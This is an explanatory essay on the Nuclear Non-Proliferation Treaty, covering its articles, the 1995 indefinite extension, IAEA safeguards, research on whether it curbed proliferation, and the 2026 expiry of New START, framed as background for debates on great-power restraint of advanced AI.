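# The Weakening of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Whether Great Powers Could Restrain Transformative AI

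## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and of whom?

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states forgo nuclear weapons, five may keep them while pursuing disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy peacefully. Proposals to limit advanced AI often borrow from the treaty because it is the best-known case of rival powers agreeing to limit a dangerous technology. In a May 2023 memo, for example, the founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world was likely to need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that treaty members do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, quoted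 the memo in the magazine Asterisk and added that such analogies can break down quickly.

In this debate, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Great-power restraint means that the strongest states choose to forgo or limit something they could build, whether by treaty, by tacit understanding or out of fear of the response. The NPT mostly restrains states that are not great powers, so anyone who wants to use it as a model has to start with which states promised what.

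### Five states and everyone else

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, has eleven articles. Governments signed it in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in 1970.

The treaty's other provisions depend on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its arsenal.

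The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a record of the members' latest five-yearly meeting. Four nuclear-armed states are outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced that it was leaving.

### What the articles require

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The ban on help covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state can assist another's weapons programme, as the United States has long assisted Britain's. The article does not limit how many weapons the five build for themselves.

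Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, making them, acquiring them in some other way, or seeking help in making them. It does not forbid the technologies that lead up to a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both can serve civilian reactors or produce bomb material. Robichaud wrote that a state that owns them can stay within its obligations while standing "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

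To verify compliance with Article II, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. It also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material.

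Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state respects Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help are to pay particular attention to developing countries.

Article VI, the disarmament clause, applies to every party, though in practice it matters mainly for the five nuclear-weapon states. It requires parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. Read literally, this is a duty to negotiate, but the International Court of Justice held in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Neither the article nor the court set a deadline. Article III,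 by contrast, gives a non-nuclear-weapon state 18 months from the start of talks with the IAEA to bring its safeguards agreement into force.

Article X lets any party leave the treaty after giving three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that have put the party's supreme interests at risk, and the withdrawing state decides whether such events have occurred. Together with the right to enrich uranium, the right to withdraw makes possible what arms control specialists call breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond.

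### The bargain and its critics

Together, the articles set out an exchange. Non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and open their nuclear industries to inspectors. In return, they receive access to civilian technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states will work towards giving up their own weapons. They also gain a way to show their neighbours that they are not building a bomb, and to learn the same about them, though no article lists this as part of the exchange. Robichaud thinks this mutual assurance solved a collective action problem that could otherwise have produced costly regional arms races.

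Critics, most persistently India, called the treaty discriminatory from the start, and its text does treat members unequally. It promises treatment "without discrimination" only for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states and optional for the five nuclear-weapon states. The prohibition in Article II takes effect at once, while the matching obligation in Article VI requires only negotiation. The five can also block any amendment, because Article VIII requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state as well as a majority of all parties.

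Many governments had doubts about the treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). France and China, two of the states that benefited from the cut-off date, did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join at first, and some of them had active weapons programmes.

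The bargain can be defended on the grounds that it did not create the inequality. Five states already had the bomb in 1968, and a non-nuclear state could reasonably prefer a world with five such powers to one with twenty. This explains why a state would sign, but it is a weaker reason to accept two classes of state permanently, a question the parties had to face in 1995.

### The price of permanence

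Article X of the treaty called for a conference 25 years after entry into force, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. Many non-nuclear-weapon states, particularly developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, arrived disappointed with the progress on disarmament. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts their fear that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever and escape any accountability for eliminating them.

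A majority of the treaty's parties supported extending it indefinitely. Canada submitted a proposal to do so on behalf of 103 parties, and eight more sponsored it later, bringing the total to 111 of 178, according to the meeting record of the United Nations (1995). Indonesia and a smaller group wanted rolling periods of 25 years instead, which would have kept the question open. Yet the supporters of indefinite extension were reluctant to force a ballot. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks, reported that many northern governments worried the treaty would lose authority if it were extended by a contested vote.

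Indonesia and South Africa proposed the way out, which was to tie the extension to a set of commitments. The texts that the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) adopted included these:

- Negotiators would complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests no later than 1996.
- Talks would begin immediately on a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need, for weapons.
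- The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.
- The parties would consider further steps, perhaps a binding treaty, to assure non-nuclear members against nuclear attack or the threat of it.
- Review conferences would continue every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before, and would look forward as well as back.

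The parties also agreed that exporters should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. Kimball and Rydell note that many suppliers ignored that condition after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India.

A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute reported that Arab states led by Egypt had made clear that their agreement depended on progress on Israel's nuclear programme. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom sponsored the resolution that passed, a weaker version of a draft by 14 Arab states. It urged every state in the region to join the NPT "without exception" and did not name Israel.

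With this package in place, nobody called for a vote. The conference recorded that a majority supported indefinite extension, and Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, count 174 of the 178 parties as having approved the decisions on that basis. A Canadian ambassador described the aim as "permanence with accountability".

The decision to extend the treaty indefinitely mentions the disarmament principles and the stronger reviews only in its preamble, and its operative sentence sets no conditions. The treaty would therefore continue even if the nuclear-weapon states failed to meet their commitments. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their one piece of legal leverage, the possibility of letting the treaty lapse, in exchange for political promises, of which only the test ban had a deadline. A dissatisfied member could then only press its case at a review conference or withdraw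 under Article X.

### How inspectors check

The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists different types of agreement for different classes of state. Non-nuclear-weapon parties sign comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material. Each state declares what material it holds and provides the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the state's reports, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA can make routine inspections on a schedule or at short notice, but only at the points in a facility where it expects material to flow. The agency can seek a special inspection if a state's explanations do not satisfy it.

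In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

These safeguards work best on material that a state has declared. Iraq, an NPT party, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War, and special UN inspection teams destroyed it. In response, the IAEA's Board of Governors in 1997 approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to help inspectors find what a state has not declared. A state that accepts it must provide information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites. It must also report on related research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can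 visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice, and can collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

The protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, the IAEA reported. Its absence limits what the agency can conclude, as the IAEA findings for 2024 show:

| Agreement in force | States | What the IAEA could conclude for 2024 |
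|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for states with little or no material | 15 | Nothing |
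| Voluntary agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |

The agency could report both no sign of hidden material and no misuse of declared material only for the 75 states in the top row. The number for 2025 was again 75, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A state's absence from that group is not evidence of cheating. Ukraine, for instance, is absent because wartime conditions outside its control keep inspectors from some of its material.

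The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, each has volunteered some civilian sites and concluded an Additional Protocol, but the IAEA lets them choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. The 1995 principles postpone universal safeguards until nuclear weapons are completely eliminated.

### Enforcement and disarmament without a timetable

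Inspectors who find a violation can do little about it themselves. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), they report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. A government determined to build a bomb could still refuse and tolerate the IAEA's penalties. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights.

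Stronger measures are up to the Security Council. It has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. Enforcement therefore depends on those five agreeing about each case. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the mandate of the UN's panel of experts on Iran, according to a British government statement carried by Newsroom America. The treaty has no enforcement body of its own to act when the Council is divided. Much of the pressure on would-be proliferators comes instead from the wider set of treaties, institutions and norms that *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Elbahtimy, 2025) calls the regime.

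The NPT does not even provide for inspection of disarmament. It assigns no agency to count the five nuclear-weapon states' warheads or judge whether they negotiate in good faith, and it sets no deadline for reductions. The parties collectively judge these states' conduct only at the review conferences, which try to adopt their conclusions by consensus, so a single party can block a finding against itself.

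## Did the treaty keep the number of nuclear-armed states low?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Early in 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, thought there might be twelve within ten years. According to the account in Asterisk, a secret study that McNamara gave President John F. Kennedy named eight states that could join the existing four by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many more might follow as weapons programmes became two to five times cheaper. A month later Kennedy told a news conference that he saw the possibility of a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb, a remark that the Washington think tank CSIS quotes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

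By 1973, six states had nuclear weapons. China had tested one in 1964 and Israel had secretly built one in 1967, joining the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. So half of the eight countries McNamara had named eventually got the bomb. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. Pakistan and North Korea, which he had not named, also got it.

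The forecasts themselves explain some of the gap between forecast and outcome. Kennedy described a possibility without saying it was likely. Many forecasters also assumed that the only real barrier was technical. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to, but at that point only three countries had made one. The treaty did not immediately change this outlook. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more states that had both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons.

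Even so, *Durable institution under fire*, an article on the treaty's prospects, cites earlier research that counted more than 30 states that have explored the nuclear option at some time, and only ten have built nuclear weapons. The timing seems to favor the treaty, since no state has produced a nuclear weapon while it was a member under inspection. Six of the ten had built theirs before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty when they built theirs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

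### States that did not want the bomb were the likeliest to sign

That record would look much the same if the treaty had done nothing. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by renouncing them and gains access to civilian technology and the goodwill of its neighbours, while a government that wants them has a reason to stay out. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts therefore think that the treaty attracts states that would not have built nuclear weapons anyway, and that it does not restrain them.

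An invented example with 100 states shows why simple comparisons cannot establish whether the treaty had an effect. Each state that wants the bomb has a one-in-two chance of starting a weapons programme unless something stops it, and the others never start one. The table gives two versions of this world, one in which the treaty has no effect and one in which it stops five programmes.

| | Treaty has no effect | Treaty restrains members |
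|---|---|---|
| Members that want the bomb | 4 | 14 |
| Members that do not | 76 | 66 |
| Non-members that want the bomb | 16 | 16 |
| Non-members that do not | 4 | 4 |
| Members that start a programme | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Non-members that start a programme | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Programmes there would be without the treaty | 10 | 15 |

In both worlds, an outside observer would see 2.5% of members and 40% of non-members start a weapons programme. The observer could tell the worlds apart only by knowing which states want the bomb. In the world where the treaty has no effect, half of those states start a programme, whether or not they are members. In the world where the treaty restrains its members, half of the non-members that want the bomb start a programme, compared with one in seven of the members that want it. But nobody can observe what a government wants, and a government that wants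 the bomb has strong reason to hide it.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to get around this problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes it in detail. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

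Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, based on its other characteristics. They then paired country-years with similar estimates, one inside the treaty and one outside it, and ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, nearly a sixfold difference. Membership was also associated with a lower chance of acquiring them.

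This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty mattered, but it depends on how well the matching accounts for states' hidden nuclear ambitions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model measures states' preferences imperfectly, though their sensitivity tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The data are also uncertain, because governments keep weapons programmes secret and researchers therefore disagree about when programmes began and ended. So few states have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, raised this problem in a 2011 review of research on the causes of proliferation.

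Better matching would still not separate the treaty's effect from the effects of what came with joining it, such as inspections, reactor sales and often pressure from a powerful ally. If that pressure led a state both to ratify the treaty and to abandon its weapons work, the comparison would count the ally's influence as an effect of the treaty.

The treaty's clearest direct contribution is information about secret nuclear programmes. IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described Iran's secret nuclear work in detail, and inspectors also helped expose North Korea's. But they missed Iraq's programme, which in 1991 was less than a year from a first test by some later estimates, and largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The information helps only if governments act on it, because the treaty leaves the response to them.

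### Protection, pressure and weak demand

For many industrial states, the obvious alternative to building a bomb was relying on a nuclear-armed ally. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes the arrangement as transactional. After India's test, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc.

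A promise of protection may not have been enough by itself. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. It is also hard to separate the effect of a promise from that of the troops who back it up, and the historian Hal Brands asks how much credit each deserves for American allies' restraint in West Germany and South Korea.

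The widest-ranging version of this argument is "Strategies of Inhibition" by the historian Francis Gavin, which Brands reviewed in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Gavin holds that stopping other states from getting independent nuclear forces was a central aim of American strategy after 1945, comparable to containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets. The United States pursued this aim with treaties, coercion and assurances, against friends as well as enemies. When prevention failed, it tried to reverse or soften the consequences. Gavin thinks that without these efforts there might be many more nuclear-armed states.

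The reviewers admired the article but questioned its scope. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, noted that if civilian nuclear cooperation and American warheads on allied soil both count as non-proliferation, it is hard to say what does not. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich thought such accounts can overstate the consistency of American policy. The United States had itself spread nuclear technology abroad under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s.

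Coercion is easiest to see in the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. After the United States withdrew an army division from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee's government began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of a power reactor and the wider security relationship, and they also lobbied the French. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

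In Taiwan, a research institute with military links worked on extracting plutonium. The United States pressed the government into renouncing reprocessing in 1976 and made it dismantle the relevant facilities the following year. Covert work resumed in the 1980s and ended in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. American officials then insisted that Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

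Both governments had already joined the NPT when they gave way. Taiwan ratified it in 1970. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, under pressure from the United States and Canada, but kept trying to buy the French plant for months afterwards. Membership did not end the work in either case, though the treaty gave American officials a standard to hold the two governments to.

Bell's (2023) article on US non-proliferation policy lists both, along with West Germany and Sweden, among the states that the United States coerced or persuaded. Lanoszka (2018) is more sceptical in *Atomic assurance*, a study of alliances and proliferation. He finds that American coercion of allies mattered less than analysts have assumed, and that it is easier to prevent an ally from starting a programme than to stop one already under way. He attributes much of the success the United States did have to its allies'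 economic and technological dependence on it.

Dependence is also central to the case for sanctions. Sanctions have a poor record of ending existing weapons programmes, but in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that they succeed by deterring governments from starting new ones. American legislation made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and governments that relied on American trade, aid or protection could then expect to be sanctioned if they started a programme. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly insulated from the United States, so the sanctions imposed on them usually failed.

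Miller argues that selection again distorts the record, this time by making the policy look less effective than it was, because its successes are programmes that never began. This would explain the decline in new programmes after the 1970s, but it is hard to prove because a deterred government leaves much the same evidence as an uninterested one.

Export controls made building a bomb slower and more expensive. In 1974 nuclear suppliers agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. The group now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group later added voluntary guidelines for sensitive technology. These controls did not stop Pakistan, where Abdul Qadeer Khan built an illicit procurement network, or North Korea. A government willing to accept the expense and delay could still build a bomb. The delay was useful mainly because it gave other states time to discover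 the program and apply pressure.

All this concerns states that were at least tempted to build a bomb, and most were not. Robichaud argues that the number of nuclear-armed states stayed low because the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb. Sagan groups the motives for building one under security, domestic politics and norms, which include prestige, and for most governments none of these was strong. The political scientist Etel Solingen adds in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment to stay in power had more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders who kept their economies closed.

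Weak demand probably explains why most states without nuclear weapons don't have them. It is a weaker explanation for the countries on McNamara's list and the others that had started work. It is also not independent of the other explanations. Japan presumably wanted a bomb less because it had an American guarantee, and South Korea wanted one more when American troops left. A convincing account has to explain both the many states that were willing to go without nuclear weapons and the few that were not.

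### How the superpowers enforced the rule together

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to supply one. They combine two popular views of the treaty that they consider incomplete. In the "grand bargain" view, states without the bomb willingly accepted the treaty's exchange, while in the "cartel" view, the superpowers imposed an unequal rule on everyone else.

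Their game-theoretic model starts from the claim that most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, and will forgo the bomb as long as they expect their rivals to do the same. A few states, the potential spoilers, want it regardless. Unless someone coerces them into stopping, their neighbours lose their reason for holding back and the voluntary bargain collapses. Coercion takes considerable resources, and the superpowers could manage it only because there were few spoilers. The bargain therefore depends on the superpower cartel to coerce the spoilers, which the cartel can do only while the bargain keeps their number small.

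The theory also explains why the two rivals had to work together. A superpower that coerced a client alone would bear the whole burden, and its rival could offer the client protection or arm its own clients with nuclear weapons while the other side's had none. Each superpower was therefore willing to enforce the rule only if the other did too. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two sides reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

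Ireland and other countries had been asking for a treaty since the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting one only in the mid-1960s (Gibbons 2021). Until then, Coe and Vaynman argue, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. That changed after France used its new nuclear status to act independently within NATO and China quarrelled openly with the Soviet Union. Nuclear-armed allies had proved harder to control. A ban on new nuclear states would protect each superpower's lead over its rivals and its control over its own allies.

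The main obstacle was West Germany. The United States had been planning a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet under joint NATO control, and Soviet leaders feared any step that brought the Germans closer to a bomb. The research organisation CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments reached a compromise from 1964 to 1966. The United States dropped the fleet, and the Soviet Union in effect accepted that American warheads could stay in allied countries under American control. The ban on transfers in Article I fits that compromise. The superpowers had already agreed on this clause, the most sensitive in the treaty, when other governments received the draft.

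Coe and Vaynman present evidence that, after 1968, the superpowers pressed reluctant governments to sign the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and avoided helping or reassuring states that the other superpower was trying to stop. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to several earlier studies.

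The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. Nuti thinks French and Chinese disobedience mattered less than the fact that the Soviet Union was nearing strategic parity with the United States. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, which required keeping the bomb out of German hands. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and added that a bomb in India or Pakistan would not cause serious international tension.

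The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to negotiate a similar treaty. If Coe and Vaynman are right, great powers can cooperate because a technology makes their allies harder to manage. If Nuti is right, they must first feel threatened by each other, and they then agree to restrict third parties as part of a wider settlement.

### Israel, Pakistan and India

The collusion theory is least able to explain states that wanted the bomb, stayed outside the treaty and got the bomb anyway. The United States tried to keep Israel from building one and failed. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or declare a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. American governments later made similar arrangements with Pakistan and South Africa.

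Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who studied all three cases, see these deals as a fallback within non-proliferation policy rather than an abandonment of it. An open test could have provoked neighbours into starting their own programmes, and silence reduced that danger. Some evidence supports this view. South Africa never revealed its weapons before dismantling them, and Israel still has not acknowledged having any. But Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further if the three countries had been less useful. For instance, it could have refused to sell Israel F-4 fighter aircraft unless Israel signed the treaty.

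The United States made the trade-off explicit in Pakistan's case. It had opposed the country's nuclear programme, but after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in December 1979, it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, said that although the United States still objected to the programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". President Ronald Reagan gave the treaty less weight than Carter had. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

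Soviet leaders behaved in much the same way towards India. While the treaty was under negotiation, Indian criticism of it annoyed them because it might encourage West German resistance. By the time of India's test in 1974, West Germany had signed, and Soviet leaders saw a nuclear-armed India as a useful counterweight to China. They did not criticise the test. Nuti concludes from such cases that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

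Friendship cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan were American friends too. Kroenig, a political scientist, contrasts two theories of why great powers oppose some nuclear programmes more than others. In the first, they mind less when friends get the bomb. In the second, they object wherever they can project military power, because a nuclear-armed state there would limit their freedom to act. American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan fits the second theory better. The United States was also in a stronger bargaining position with those two, because each needed American protection more than the United States needed any particular favour from it. With Pakistan in 1980, by contrast, the United States badly wanted something in return.

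Kaplow (2015) offers another reason for uneven treatment. States nearly always decide for themselves whether to punish a violator, and Kaplow argues that they look for signs of whether the violator will respond, such as its membership in other non-proliferation agreements.

These cases are evidence against a strong version of the collusion theory, in which the superpowers stopped anyone who would not comply. A weaker version, in which they enforced the rule when doing so was worthwhile, is more plausible but harder to test, because any failure to act can be taken as proof that acting was not worthwhile. The exceptions were also few enough for the voluntary half of the bargain to hold. Most of Israel's and India's neighbours stayed in the treaty or joined it later, and only Pakistan responded by building a bomb.

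The superpower collusion theory has more trouble explaining the years after 1991, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty in the 1990s, and its members made it permanent. The CSIS analysis of the treaty's effect points out that something besides superpower collusion must have contributed. *A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, argues that American dominance strengthened enforcement. During the Cold War, a state that resisted one superpower could sometimes protect itself by exploiting the rivalry between the two, an option that disappeared after 1991.

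On either reading, enforcement depended on relations among the strongest states, and those relations have changed again. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. Bell expects the United States to have to offer more for each non-proliferation deal as its leverage declines.

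### A rule for everyone else

The superpowers dropped the idea of giving nuclear weapons to their allies, and the United States accepted friction with West Germany as a result. But they did not apply comparable pressure to themselves. South Korea risked losing American protection if it bought a reprocessing plant, while no state could make a similar threat to the United States or the Soviet Union over Article VI, the clause on disarmament. Gavin, in the introduction to *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), doubts that either superpower took its obligations under that article very seriously. The two had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

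One of the main tools of enforcement worked against disarmament. To persuade an ally that it did not need its own bomb, the United States had to promise to defend it with American nuclear weapons, and Gavin notes that this required the United States to have more nuclear forces.

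## How have the nuclear powers weakened their side of the bargain?

The United States and Russia have cut their combined arsenal from 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War to about 10,500. Defenders of their record under Article VI, the disarmament clause, can cite this reduction, but the continuing decline now comes only from dismantling warheads that had already left service. Since February 2026, no treaty has limited how many warheads the two countries deploy.

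### The last cap expires

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. The treaty covered strategic weapons, meaning those on long-range missiles and heavy bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers. A limit of 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, made it harder to expand quickly from a reserve. Each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases. They also exchanged data on their forces and the signals that missiles transmit during test flights.

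New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it for five more. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused, and President Joe Biden agreed to the full five years soon after taking office.

In early 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in response. The last American declaration, in March 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

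The limits held up better than the checks. State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. American analysts had to base that judgement on satellite and other intelligence.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi at the last moment (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, later said he knew of no such agreement. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would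 stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

American officials had two objections to continuing with New START. It did not cover Russia's non-strategic weapons, which have shorter ranges. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that Russia has about 1,800 of these warheads, compared with 200 for the United States. The treaty also did not cover China, whose arsenal is growing. Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

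China refused to join. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their arsenals first, and the foreign ministry added that China's arsenal is far smaller than theirs. China also ties arms control to the rest of its relationship with the United States. The two countries held one round of nuclear talks in November 2023, and China then dropped the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

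Both governments have a point. China has roughly an eighth as many warheads as the United States, and it is adding them faster than any other country. But the American objections better support seeking a wider treaty later than refusing a one-year freeze, since the United States and Russia had both planned their forces on the assumption that the limits would stay. Trump told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. Critics of the freeze could reply that Russia had already suspended the treaty and that the freeze would have no inspections.

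Either side could now expand its deployed arsenal fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both sides loaded all their missiles and bombers to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the federation thinks this is highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might win a race to add warheads.

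### More usable warheads

Kristensen and Korda compile the yearly estimates of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the table, "usable" warheads are those deployed or in storage for possible use, and the last column adds retired ones.

| State | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 | Total, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
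| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
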